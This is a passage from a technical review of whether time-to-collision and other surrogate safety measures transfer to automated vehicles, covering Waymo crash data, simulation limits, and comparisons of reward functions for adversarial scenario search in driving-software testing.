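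TTC falls to zero in each of those ten crashes, but they could not be predicted from TTC in the encounters that the system handled. The extreme-value method would have the same difficulty here as with the 100-Car near-crashes, which came from a different kind of event than the crashes did. Late detection is easier to notice, because a vehicle that has this fault repeatedly lets TTC fall to low values, such as 1 second, before braking for objects in plain view.

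Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated perception errors in software for driverless lorries. In each run, a car cut in ahead of the lorry while random noise shifted the car's perceived position. A standard car-following model crashed in 40 percent of runs, while the commercial software crashed in none of 2,000. The crash rate therefore depended heavily on which program was driving.

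They then trained a statistical model to find noise that would make the commercial software fail. With this noise, minimum TTC fell below 1.5 seconds in 19 of 300 runs, and nine of those 19 ended in a collision. In the Kansas City data, fewer than one left-turn conflict in a thousand ended in a crash. The two rates are not directly comparable, because they use different definitions of a conflict and the noise was chosen to cause failures. But a low TTC is a much worse sign when the vehicle has misjudged where the other car is.

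### Conflicts involving automated vehicles

Other drivers may also change their behaviour around automated vehicles. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses data from Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, to compare 706 cut-ins ahead of a Waymo car with 3,172 ahead of nearby human drivers. The median gap was 7.6 metres ahead of the Waymo cars and 9.6 metres ahead of the human drivers. A difference remained between cut-ins at similar speeds. However, gaps below 5 metres were less common ahead of the Waymo cars, at 9 percent against 14 percent.

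Drivers may be taking advantage of a car they expect to give way, or they may have correctly judged that it brakes reliably. If the car did not brake as expected, the same gap would be more dangerous under the first explanation than under the second.

TTC was of little use for these cut-ins. It was undefined in 91 percent of those ahead of a Waymo car, because the merging driver was going at least as fast as the Waymo and the gap was not closing. Alhuraish and colleagues interpret the merging drivers' higher speed as a sign of greater risk, although a faster car in front widens the gap. They also report a median smallest distance during the manoeuvre of 12.1 metres, which is larger than the median gap on entering the lane. This should be impossible under their definitions, so their distance figures need some caution. The same discrepancy appears for human drivers, so the comparison between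 the two groups may still hold.

Other work found that people change their behavior less around automated vehicles. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) compared minimum time-to-collision and post-encroachment time in recordings by Waymo and Lyft vehicles. It concludes that human drivers remain about as aggressive towards automated vehicles as towards each other.

The way TTC is summarised can also affect whether human drivers or automated vehicles look safer. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) found that automated vehicles generally kept a higher TTC to pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers did, but fell below 3 seconds more often, for a shorter time on each occasion. Counting these occasions could therefore favour the human drivers, while adding up the time below 3 seconds could favour the automated vehicles. Crash data would be needed to show which measure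 is the better guide to safety.

Researchers have also applied extreme-value models to data from automated vehicles. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* describes a 2025 study by Anis and colleagues that combined two-dimensional TTC with such a model to estimate crash risk on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. A 2026 extension added near misses with roadside infrastructure. Both studies use the vehicles' sensors to observe traffic, and they estimate risk on those roads, not the crash rate of the automated vehicles.

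### What the crash records show

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, enough to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable roads. The reduction varies greatly by type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
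|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

These are the company's own comparisons, but researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large reduction. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the report of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. They counted 64 crashes that met this test over 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Injury figures somewhat overstate how well the software drives, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside.

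If each type of conflict were as likely to end in an injury crash for a Waymo car as for a human driver, Waymo's injury-crash rates would imply that its cars have 96 percent fewer conflicts at intersections but only 48 percent fewer front-to-rear conflicts. Crash rates alone cannot show whether the cars get into fewer conflicts, avoid a crash in a larger share of them, or both. Finding out requires conflict counts from the same miles.

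In front-to-rear crashes, it also matters which driver has to react. Teoh and colleagues found 15 two-vehicle crashes of this type, and in 13 the other vehicle ran into the Waymo. Waymo cars hit the vehicle ahead at a rate 91 percent below that of human drivers. Their rate of being hit from behind was 40 percent lower than that of human drivers, but this difference could be due to chance.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar pattern in federal reports from all American operators, although Waymo accounted for most of the driverless crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. For human-driven vehicles, the two numbers are equal. Automated vehicles may brake abruptly and so get hit more often, which would make them look less prone to hitting others than they are.

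Jang also found that the share of crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path was 23 to 46 percent as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. Left turns across oncoming traffic had by far the higher of the two Kansas City ratios used earlier, so applying those ratios to automated vehicles could easily predict the wrong mix of crashes. However, a language model assigned the crash types from written reports, and the federal data offer no direct way to check its accuracy for this type.

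Evidence from human drivers is directly relevant when a human driver approaches a Waymo from behind, because the human has to brake. But a search for the Waymo's failures mainly concerns cases where the Waymo approaches someone else and its software has to brake. The human evidence is least relevant to these cases, and there have been few such crashes to study.

### A validation that is still missing

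No published study appears to have validated TTC, PET or any other surrogate measure against the crashes of automated vehicles. Validation requires data on both conflicts and crashes from the same vehicles, along with the distance driven, but each comparison above covers only conflicts or only crashes. Waymo is the only operator to publish its driverless mileage in enough detail for Teoh and colleagues to calculate a crash rate.

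Li, Shahane and colleagues cite a study that found that confirming the safety of automated driving from crashes alone would take decades of data. Counts of less serious crashes, however, are becoming large enough to be useful. Waymo's 88 front-to-rear injury crashes would give a crash-to-conflict ratio with a relative error of about 11 percent from chance alone. But if Waymo vehicles struck the other vehicle in the same share of these crashes as in the 15 earlier ones, only about 12 of the 88 involve a Waymo vehicle's own failure to stop, and the error for those would be about 29 percent.

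A ratio may also go out of date. Human reaction times change little from year to year, but *VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that manufacturers continuously update their driving software over the air. An update that halves the number of missed obstacles changes the ratio as soon as it is installed. By the time a fleet has had enough crashes to validate a measure, it may no longer be running the software that caused them.

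### From the road to the simulator

A search usually takes place in simulation, which could change the relationship between conflicts and crashes again, partly because simulated road users may not behave like real ones. Rahmani and colleagues criticise popular simulators for controlling the surrounding traffic with simple rules or replaying recorded movements, neither of which captures how real drivers interact. For example, if the vehicle under test brakes in a replayed scene, the car behind follows its recorded path and may run into it, whereas a real driver would have slowed down and avoided the crash.

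Conflicts in simulated traffic can also differ from those in real traffic. Alhuraish and colleagues point out that common simulators base the gaps that drivers accept on studies of human traffic, so they may produce too few close cut-ins ahead of automated vehicles. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* applies the extreme-value method to simulated traffic, but the method does not remove such errors, because its estimates depend on how realistically the simulated drivers get into conflicts.

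Sensors are another source of error. Some simulators give the driving software the exact position of every object, so it can never overlook one, and the third case in the earlier table cannot occur. Warner and colleagues made their lorry tests more demanding by adding noise to the perceived position of the nearest vehicle. They based the noise on the required sensor accuracy, and argue that a sensor that meets this requirement should do at least as well on the road. Their argument is reasonable for errors in position, but it does not cover objects that the system fails to detect.

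Small errors in simulating the vehicle's own response can matter just as much. In the earlier example, the simulated system reacted in 0.3 seconds, braked at 8 metres per second squared and stopped 9 metres short of the queue. Suppose the real vehicle takes 0.5 seconds to react, because of a processing delay that the simulator leaves out, and a damp road limits its braking to 6 metres per second squared. It would hit the queue at 6.3 metres per second, even though TTC was the same 2 seconds when the queue appeared.

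A measure fitted only to simulated conflicts can also fail on the road, as Li, Zhong and colleagues' risk score did. A more realistic simulator might give better results.

One remedy is to mix real and simulated parts. Cui and colleagues built a test site where 14 real automated vehicles can interact with simulated traffic. Comparing the results with road experiments can show whether a vehicle behaves on the road as it did in the test. When a test proves unrealistic, the platform replaces some simulated parts with physical ones. A tester would still need crash data to learn whether low TTC values on the site indicate a high risk of crashes on the road.

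### What carries over

Despite these differences, the same physics applies to automated vehicles and human drivers. At 20 metres per second, no driver, human or automated, who brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop for a stationary obstacle less than 1.25 seconds away, even with an instant reaction. Required deceleration and Delta-V also mean the same for both. An impact at a given speed injures a pedestrian equally whether a person or a program was driving.

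A search may not need a human threshold or crash-to-conflict ratio, because it only has to rank scenarios correctly. For a given driver, closing speed and braking ability, a shorter initial TTC always leaves less room to stop. The person in the example needs a TTC of 2.75 seconds to stop in time and the system needs 1.55, but 1 second is worse than 2 for both. This is the best argument for using a measure from human traffic to test software, and it does not depend on how similar the two drivers' crash rates are.

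The argument that a shorter time-to-collision (TTC) means greater danger assumes that the driver responds equally well in the scenarios being compared. An automated system may stop for a brightly lit car at a TTC of 2 seconds but fail to detect an overturned lorry at 5 seconds, which makes the lorry more dangerous despite the longer TTC. TTC is therefore more reliable for finding cut-ins that leave the vehicle too little room to brake than for finding objects that its sensors miss.

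## Rewards tried in practice and what the experiments show

Testers can also judge a reward by running the search and counting the failures it finds. Most such experiments compare a guided search with random testing, and very few compare time-to-collision (TTC) with another reward on the same vehicle. The experiments therefore show that guidance helps, but they seldom show which measure guides the search best.

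### Guided searches against random testing

In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for crashes by two prototype emergency-braking systems. They built their scenarios from the tests of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, with up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians. A genetic algorithm started with 40 scenarios, favoured those with a low time-to-collision, and ran for five generations. Six of these searches made up a set of about 1,000 tests, and they ran ten sets on each system.

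For comparison, the researchers also tried combinatorial testing, which uses no score. It chooses scenarios so that every pair of parameter values, or every combination of three, appears at least once. Covering the pairs took 978 tests, and covering the combinations of three took 21,418. The researchers also ran ten random sets of 978 tests on each system.

| Method | Tests ending in a crash, first system | Tests ending in a crash, second system |
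|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm rewarding low TTC | 19.9% | 42.1% |
| Random testing | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Every pair of values | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Every combination of three values | 8.6% | 8.9% |

The guided search produced five times as many crashes per test as random testing on the first system and twelve times as many on the second. On the second system, the share of its tests that ended in a crash ranged from 11 percent in one set to 71 percent in another, probably because some searches found a region with many crashes early and stayed there.

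This concentration can make the guided search miss other types of crash. On the first system, the front of the car hit the second pedestrian in 9 guided tests and 8 random ones, even though the guided search found five times as many crashes overall. On the second system, neither method found any crashes of this type in more than 9,000 tests, while the largest combinatorial suite found 286, about 15 percent of all its crashes.

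Klück and colleagues explain that the first pedestrian steps out from the right, sometimes from behind parked cars, while the second has to cross the oncoming lane first and is easier to see. Crashes with the first pedestrian are therefore easier to cause, and a search that rewards only low time-to-collision gives no extra reward for finding a rarer kind of crash.

Two shorter papers also favour genetic algorithms. *Genetic algorithm based test parameter optimization for ADAS* (2019) found that a search rewarding low TTC was more likely than random selection to produce a critical scenario when a car approached another from behind. *Performance Comparison of Two Search-Based Testing Strategies for ADAS System Validation* added simulated annealing to the comparison, a method that alters a scenario step by step and sometimes accepts a worse version to avoid getting stuck. The genetic algorithm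 needed the fewest runs of the three methods. But each search stopped once TTC fell below a threshold, so the result measures how quickly each method lowers TTC, not how many faults it finds.

### Covering the failures

Developers want to know the full range of conditions in which a vehicle fails. In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) measured how well searches cover that range. They tested an industrial valet-parking system in a scenario where a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle. The search varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and when the pedestrian started walking.

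The reward had two parts: the distance between the car and the pedestrian, and the car's speed when they were closest. It did not use time-to-collision. The search used Pareto optimisation rather than adding the two parts together, so it preferred one scenario to another only if it was better on one objective and no worse on the other.

To find out where the failures were, the researchers first simulated a grid of 15,625 scenarios, which took about 43 hours. They gave each method 2,000 runs, repeated this ten times, and calculated the average distance from each failure on the grid to the nearest failure the method had found. A small average means the method left few gaps in its coverage of the known failures.

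Two common Pareto searches, the genetic algorithm NSGA-II and the particle swarm OMOPSO, covered the failures no better than random testing. Random testing beat NSGA-II under the broadest of three definitions of failure and matched it under the two narrower ones. The results were similar for a program that reads handwritten digits. Rewarding NSGA-II for finding new kinds of scenario closed about half the gap to random testing, averaged over both systems, but did not put it ahead.

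Sorokin and colleagues trace the problem to the aim of the search. Suppose a car passes 50 centimetres from the pedestrian at 2 metres per second in one scenario, and 30 centimetres away at 2.5 metres per second in another. Both may be failures, and they may have different causes. But the car in the second is closer and faster, so that scenario scores better on both objectives and replaces the first. Over time, the search concentrates on the most extreme failures and misses the rest. A better measure of danger would not change this, because the search would still move towards the most dangerous cases.

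Random testing can cover failures well only if they are fairly common. If a fault appears in one scenario out of 10,000, then 2,000 random runs have an 18 percent chance of finding it. A tester might therefore use a guided search to find the first failure, then sample at random around it to see how far the problem extends.

### Near misses as starting points

Any search guided by near misses relies on small changes to near misses often producing crashes. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested this fairly directly with a tool called Foresee. It starts with simulated drives that ended safely and looks for moments when another road user crossed the car's path or came close to it. It ranks these moments by risk and reruns a short segment around each of the riskiest with a small change. The change either replaces the nearest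 road user with a different model, such as a faster car, or alters that road user's steering.

Over 34,416 simulations, Foresee found 129 percent more failures than the same procedure with randomly chosen moments. It found 38 percent more than when SelfOracle, a neural network that predicts failures, chose the moments. Combining Foresee with DriveFuzz, an existing search tool, increased the number of failures found by up to 94 percent.

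This is good evidence that near misses are better places to search than ordinary moments. It does not specifically support TTC, since Foresee's ranking uses crossing paths and distance. Some of the collisions may have been the other road user's fault, because the altered steering angle is random and could send a vehicle straight into the car.

### Four rewards on one vehicle

Few studies directly compare TTC with other rewards. *AuthSim* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared four by training adversaries to attack the same automated vehicle on a simulated three-lane highway. Each adversary trained for 20,000 runs, and only the reward differed. One was rewarded for low TTC and another for a high required deceleration. The third adversary's reward was based on time to brake, which is how long a driver can wait before only maximum braking will prevent a collision. The fourth used AuthSim's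 own reward, which depends on the adversary's position in front of the vehicle under test.

Each adversary then produced 1,000 scenarios. Yang and colleagues called a collision valid if the vehicle under test ran into another vehicle, and invalid if another vehicle ran into it. For collisions that followed a lane change, which made up most of the valid ones, the last column gives the average time between the other car touching the lane marking and the impact.

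| Reward | All collisions | Valid | Invalid | Time from lane change to impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low TTC | 290 | 222 | 68 | 0.49 s |
| Low time to brake | 256 | 162 | 94 | 0.63 s |
| High required deceleration | 290 | 205 | 85 | 0.59 s |
| AuthSim's regions | 287 | 270 | 17 | 0.75 s |

TTC produced slightly more valid collisions than required deceleration, even though required deceleration takes speed into account in a way that TTC does not. The difference is small enough to be chance. Time to brake did worst, possibly because its formula is wrong. The correct formula divides the closing speed by twice the maximum deceleration and subtracts the result from TTC, but the paper's formula adds it. Unless the program used a negative number for the deceleration, the reward treated a faster approach as safer.

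AuthSim's reward produced about as many collisions as time-to-collision (TTC), but only a quarter as many invalid ones. It produced 270 valid collisions to TTC's 222, a larger difference than chance would likely produce in 1,000 scenarios. However, the comparison gives only one result for each reward, and training the adversaries again could change the order. The paper later lists 212 valid collisions for TTC instead of 222, which makes little difference.

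### Rewarding the adversary's position

AuthSim divides the road ahead of the vehicle under test into three regions. If *c* is the closing speed and *b* the vehicle's maximum braking, the danger region extends to

danger distance = *c*² / 2*b*

At any shorter distance, even instant braking would not prevent a collision. This is the same as saying that the required deceleration exceeds what the brakes can deliver. The next region, called the boundary region, allows for a response time ρ, during which the vehicle might still accelerate at *a*:

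boundary distance = *c*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*c* + *a*ρ)² / 2*b*

A third region, the safety region, extends further and assumes very gentle braking. With the experiment's values (*b* = 4 and *a* = 2 metres per second squared, ρ = 0.3 seconds) and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the danger region ends at 3.1 metres, the boundary region at 5.5 and the safety region at 80.

At each step, the adversary earns reward for the area of its car in each region, multiplied by that region's weight. Yang and colleagues gave the boundary region more weight than it would have in natural traffic, because a car there is a threat that the vehicle under test can still escape. This weighting removes the incentive to cut in at 2 metres, the main fault that the reward corrects.

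The formulas assume that the other car keeps its speed. If both cars travel equally fast, the danger distance is zero and the boundary region extends only 14 centimetres, so close following earns no reward, just as with TTC. The reward as printed also has no collision bonus. An adversary that stays in the boundary region keeps receiving reward, which could encourage the hovering described earlier.

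A collision can count as valid even if the vehicle could not have avoided it. With a response time of 0.3 seconds, a vehicle that crashes 0.75 seconds after a cut-in can brake for 0.45 seconds and slow by only 1.8 metres per second. Some of the 270 valid collisions may therefore have been impossible to prevent.

### Measuring the gap against a safe distance

A different correction is the score that Hauer and colleagues propose, the smallest margin over a safe distance:

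score = minimum over the run of (actual gap − safe distance)

The search minimises this score. Suppose one car travels at 2 metres per second, 3 metres behind another moving at 1 metre per second. In a second pair, both cars travel at 30 metres per second, 5 metres apart. The slow pair has the smaller gap and the lower TTC, 3 seconds compared with infinity. If the follower needs one second to respond and both cars can brake at 6 metres per second squared, the safe distances are 2.25 metres for the slow pair and 30 metres for the fast pair. Subtracting these from the actual gaps gives margins of 0.75 and −25 metres, so the search correctly selects the fast pair.

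Unlike TTC, the margin accounts for speed and detects close following, but the tester has to choose the response time and braking in the safe-distance formula. If the follower in the fast pair is software that responds in 0.1 seconds, its safe distance is only 3 metres, and the same 5-metre gap counts as safe.

Another driver can also make the margin negative by cutting into the gap. The vehicle under test has then done nothing wrong, so the tester needs another rule for how soon it must restore the distance.

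Hauer and colleagues also deal with runs in which the intended situation never arises. In their example, the vehicle under test is meant to change lanes behind one car while another car moves into the same lane. Ten parameters control the other vehicles, and in many combinations the lane change never happens, so a small margin in those runs is no use for testing lane changes.

They therefore add a term for each condition the scenario has to meet. If the vehicle should be in a gap between two cars when an event begins, the term is

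position term = distance from the vehicle to the middle of the gap, or 0 if it is already in the gap

Runs that do not meet a condition must always score worse than runs that do. The runs that do not meet it are ranked by how close they came, which guides the search towards the right situation before it optimises for danger. The method depends on the tester knowing in advance which situations matter, and it will not find failures in situations that nobody described.

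### Paying only for valid failures

A safe distance can also help decide which collisions deserve a reward. Dynasto, the system by Humeniuk and colleagues, uses it for both purposes. For a follower at speed *v*₁ and a leader at *v*₂, the safe distance is

safe distance = (*v*₁² − *v*₂²) / 2*b* + *v*₁τ + 5 metres

where *b* is 5 metres per second squared for both cars and τ is a response time of 0.2 seconds. Whenever the adversary is closer than this, it earns

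(safe distance − actual distance) / safe distance

at each step. A collision ends the run and adds 30 points if it is valid. If it is invalid, the adversary loses one point for every 5 metres by which it fell short of the safe distance when it began its manoeuvre.

A collision is invalid if the adversary cuts in too closely, brakes when it is already too close in front, or accelerates into the vehicle under test from behind. When both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, for example, the safe distance is 10 metres. If the adversary cuts in 6 metres ahead and the vehicle under test hits it, the adversary loses 0.8 points. If it moves in 12 metres ahead, brakes at once and gets hit, it earns 30 points.

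The large bonus also limits hovering, in which the adversary stays close without colliding. The adversary earns less than 1 point per step and a run lasts at most 40 steps, so hovering could in theory earn almost 40 points. But that would require keeping the measured distance near zero throughout, which is impossible without a collision.

Humeniuk and colleagues gave each method 4,000 test runs and repeated every experiment at least ten times on two driving programs. An adversary with this reward found more valid failures than an earlier one rewarded for every collision. Even a genetic algorithm that fixed all the adversary's actions in advance beat the earlier adversary, which could react to the vehicle under test. The researchers attribute this to the earlier reward, which did not favour valid failures.

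Dynasto uses 3,000 runs to train the adversary and 1,000 for a genetic search over starting positions and speeds. It found 60 to 70 percent more valid failures than training alone did with all 4,000 runs. The roughly 200 different failures for each driving program fell into about 12 patterns, such as failing to brake for a slowing car or changing lanes into an occupied space. Replacing the genetic search with a random one produced fewer failures but did not significantly change the number of patterns.

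These results depend on the validity rules, which determine both the reward and the final count. The researchers adjusted these rules using 50 scenarios they had labelled by hand. As written, the rules reject a collision if the adversary broke any rule at any time beforehand. For example, the adversary may cut in too closely, and the vehicle under test may then drop back to a safe distance. If a fault in the vehicle under test later causes a crash, that fault is not counted.

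Which failures count as valid also depends on the assumed response time. Humeniuk and colleagues chose 0.2 seconds after a market-research article put the response time of automated vehicles at about 0.1 seconds. If the real system needs 0.5 seconds, the safe distance at 25 metres per second is 17.5 metres instead of 10, and some failures they counted as valid would become invalid.

### Favouring likely behaviour

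An adversary can obey every distance rule and still drive as nobody would. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, deals with this by looking for likely failures. The pedestrian simulation by Koren and Kochenderfer mentioned earlier belongs to this line of work. In its usual form, the adversary tries to maximise

reward = log *p*(first action) + log *p*(second action) + … − penalty if no failure occurs

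where *p* is the probability of each action in real traffic. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that end in a failure, the one with the most likely sequence of actions scores highest. A crash that needs one action with a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores −6.9, while a crash that needs four actions with a probability of 1 in 10 each scores −9.2. The adversary therefore prefers the first.

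The likelihood term expresses realism as a number, but someone has to supply the probabilities. Suppose drivers start braking hard in one step out of 100 and, once braking, continue with a probability of 90 percent at each step. Ten steps of hard braking then have a probability of about 0.4 percent. A model that treats the steps as independent would put it at 1 in 100 billion billion, and the search would avoid ordinary emergency braking because the model rates it as almost impossible.

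A likely collision can also be one that the vehicle under test could not prevent. Drivers run into stationary cars from behind quite often, and the likelihood term does not discourage such crashes. The likelihood term also gives the search no direction before the first failure, so the search usually still relies on a distance term.

Cai, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Stress Test for Autonomous Vehicle via Series Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, changed the reward to account for blame and discourage repeated scenarios. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to judge whether the vehicle under test had acted properly. They also trained a series of adversaries, rewarding each one more for scenarios unlike those already in a shared collection. They compared scenarios using dynamic time warping, which matches two sequences even if one unfolds more slowly.

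Cai and colleagues report that their method found more collisions for which the vehicle under test was to blame, and more varied scenarios, than the methods they compared it with. Their approach assumes that different movements reveal different faults, but one late-braking fault can cause crashes that look quite different. Two similar crashes can also have separate causes, such as a missed detection in one and a poor decision in the other.

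Another way to stay close to real traffic is to stop asking for the most extreme scenario. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How corner is a corner case?*, let the tester request a percentile instead. Their model estimates which post-encroachment times (PET) could plausibly follow from the traffic of the past second. A request for the 90th percentile means a future with a lower PET than 90 percent of those possibilities:

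target PET = the value that only a share of 1 − *p* of natural futures would fall below

With *p* at 0.9, this might be 1 second on a quiet road and 0.3 seconds in dense traffic. The generator came within 5 percentile points of the target in 1,422 of 1,440 requests based on recorded highway traffic. Setting a target percentile lets the tester control how unusual a scenario is, which reduces the risk of meaningless extremes. The method still assumes that a lower PET means more danger. The experiment measured how accurately the generator met requests, not how many faults it exposed in driving software.

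### Asking whether the collision was avoidable

Testers want to know whether a better driver would have avoided the crash. Who hit whom, how closely the adversary cut in, and how likely its actions were are indirect signs of this. Ghazal and colleagues estimated it from the space the vehicle had in its last two seconds, using the rough rule described earlier. They applied the rule after the search, so it did not influence which scenarios the search chose.

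Teach-to-Crash uses one language model to write scenarios and a stronger one to give it new directions when progress stalls. In the study that introduced it, the method caused 136 collisions per simulated hour, compared with 179 for PAFOT, a genetic algorithm that rewards low time-to-collision and short distances. But under the study's rule, 60 percent of Teach-to-Crash's collisions were avoidable, the highest share of any method compared. That is roughly 82 avoidable collisions per hour. To match that rate, about 46 percent of PAFOT's collisions would have to be avoidable.

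The share also depended heavily on how the vehicle under test chose its speed, which differed between two sets of experiments. It was 40 percent in one set and 80 percent in the other. A tester who compares two rewards by their avoidable collisions should therefore use exactly the same vehicle for both.

The definition of success matters as much. In *AuthSim*, the other car was on average 7.2 metres away when it began to cut in before a collision. If both cars were travelling at 25 metres per second, the gap would have to be at least 10 metres under Dynasto's rules. A collision after a 7.2-metre cut-in would therefore not count, even if the vehicle under test ran into the other car and Yang and colleagues counted it as valid. Success rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers define success the same way.

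Making avoidability part of the reward would direct the search towards useful failures from the start. The tester could give no reward for a collision that a reference driver would also have had. This requires simulating each collision again with the reference driver in control, or calculating every possible escape. The result also depends on the choice of reference driver. A cautious driver slows down before a blind corner and avoids a crash that an average driver would have, so that crash counts as a failure only if the reference driver is the cautious one.

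### Pressure without contact

Some testers would rather have an adversary that makes driving difficult without trying to crash. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, compare it to an examiner who sets harder or easier questions. They control the difficulty with an angle α between 0 and 90 degrees:

reward = sin α × pressure + cos α × efficiency + terms for bad driving and collisions

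The pressure term measures how much the adversary interferes with the vehicle under test, for example by blocking it. The efficiency term rewards the adversary for reaching its own destination without delay. At 0 degrees the reward uses only the efficiency term, at 90 degrees it uses only the pressure term, and at 45 degrees it gives each a weight of 0.71.

The reward weights pressure and collisions separately, so the adversary can learn to obstruct without ramming. The car-following test described earlier goes further and gives collisions the lowest reward. Both approaches suit testers who want to know how well a vehicle copes with pushy drivers, or who plan to repeat the test with real cars.

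However, an adversary that backs off whenever a collision is near may also prevent the vehicle under test from failing. If the vehicle would have braked too late, the adversary's retreat hides the mistake. The only signs of trouble are then low TTC values or awkward manoeuvres, with no simulated collision to confirm that any of them was a fault.

### Looking at what else could have happened

These corrections all add something to an existing measure. *How unsafe was the scenario?* (2025), a paper from Eindhoven University of Technology, argues for a new measure instead. It contends that existing criticality measures do not meet the specific requirements for a cost function in a search for unknown hazards. One shortcoming of TTC as a search objective is that it gives every miss in the junction example the same infinite value.

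The proposed measure places a reference vehicle on the path the vehicle under test took and considers the other ways it could have continued from there. The more easily some of these lead to a collision, the closer the actual run was to one. The measure expresses this closeness in both time and space.

In the junction example, a slight change in the reference vehicle's speed would have caused a crash if the cars were a tenth of a second apart, but a ten-second gap would require a much larger change. A score based on such alternatives can therefore fall gradually as the gap widens, which helps guide the search toward smaller gaps in a way that TTC does not.

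The calculation is done after the simulation has finished, when the movements of all road users are known, so unlike TTC it does not have to assume that everyone else will keep a constant speed. But if it keeps those recorded movements fixed while the reference vehicle does something different, it has the same problem as replayed traffic, in which a car behind does not react when the one in front brakes.

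The score for a run can also depend on the assumed reference vehicle. One that can brake and swerve sharply has more alternative futures than an ordinary car, including more that end in a crash. Because the measure defines danger as closeness to a collision, a vehicle that another car rams at a red light would still get the highest possible score. A tester would need to add a rule for avoidability here too.

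*How unsafe was the scenario?* demonstrates the measure on intersection and highway scenarios. Scoring scenarios sensibly is a good start, but a fair test of the measure as a search objective would compare it with TTC by using each to search for failures of the same vehicle, with the same number of runs, and counting the avoidable failures each finds.
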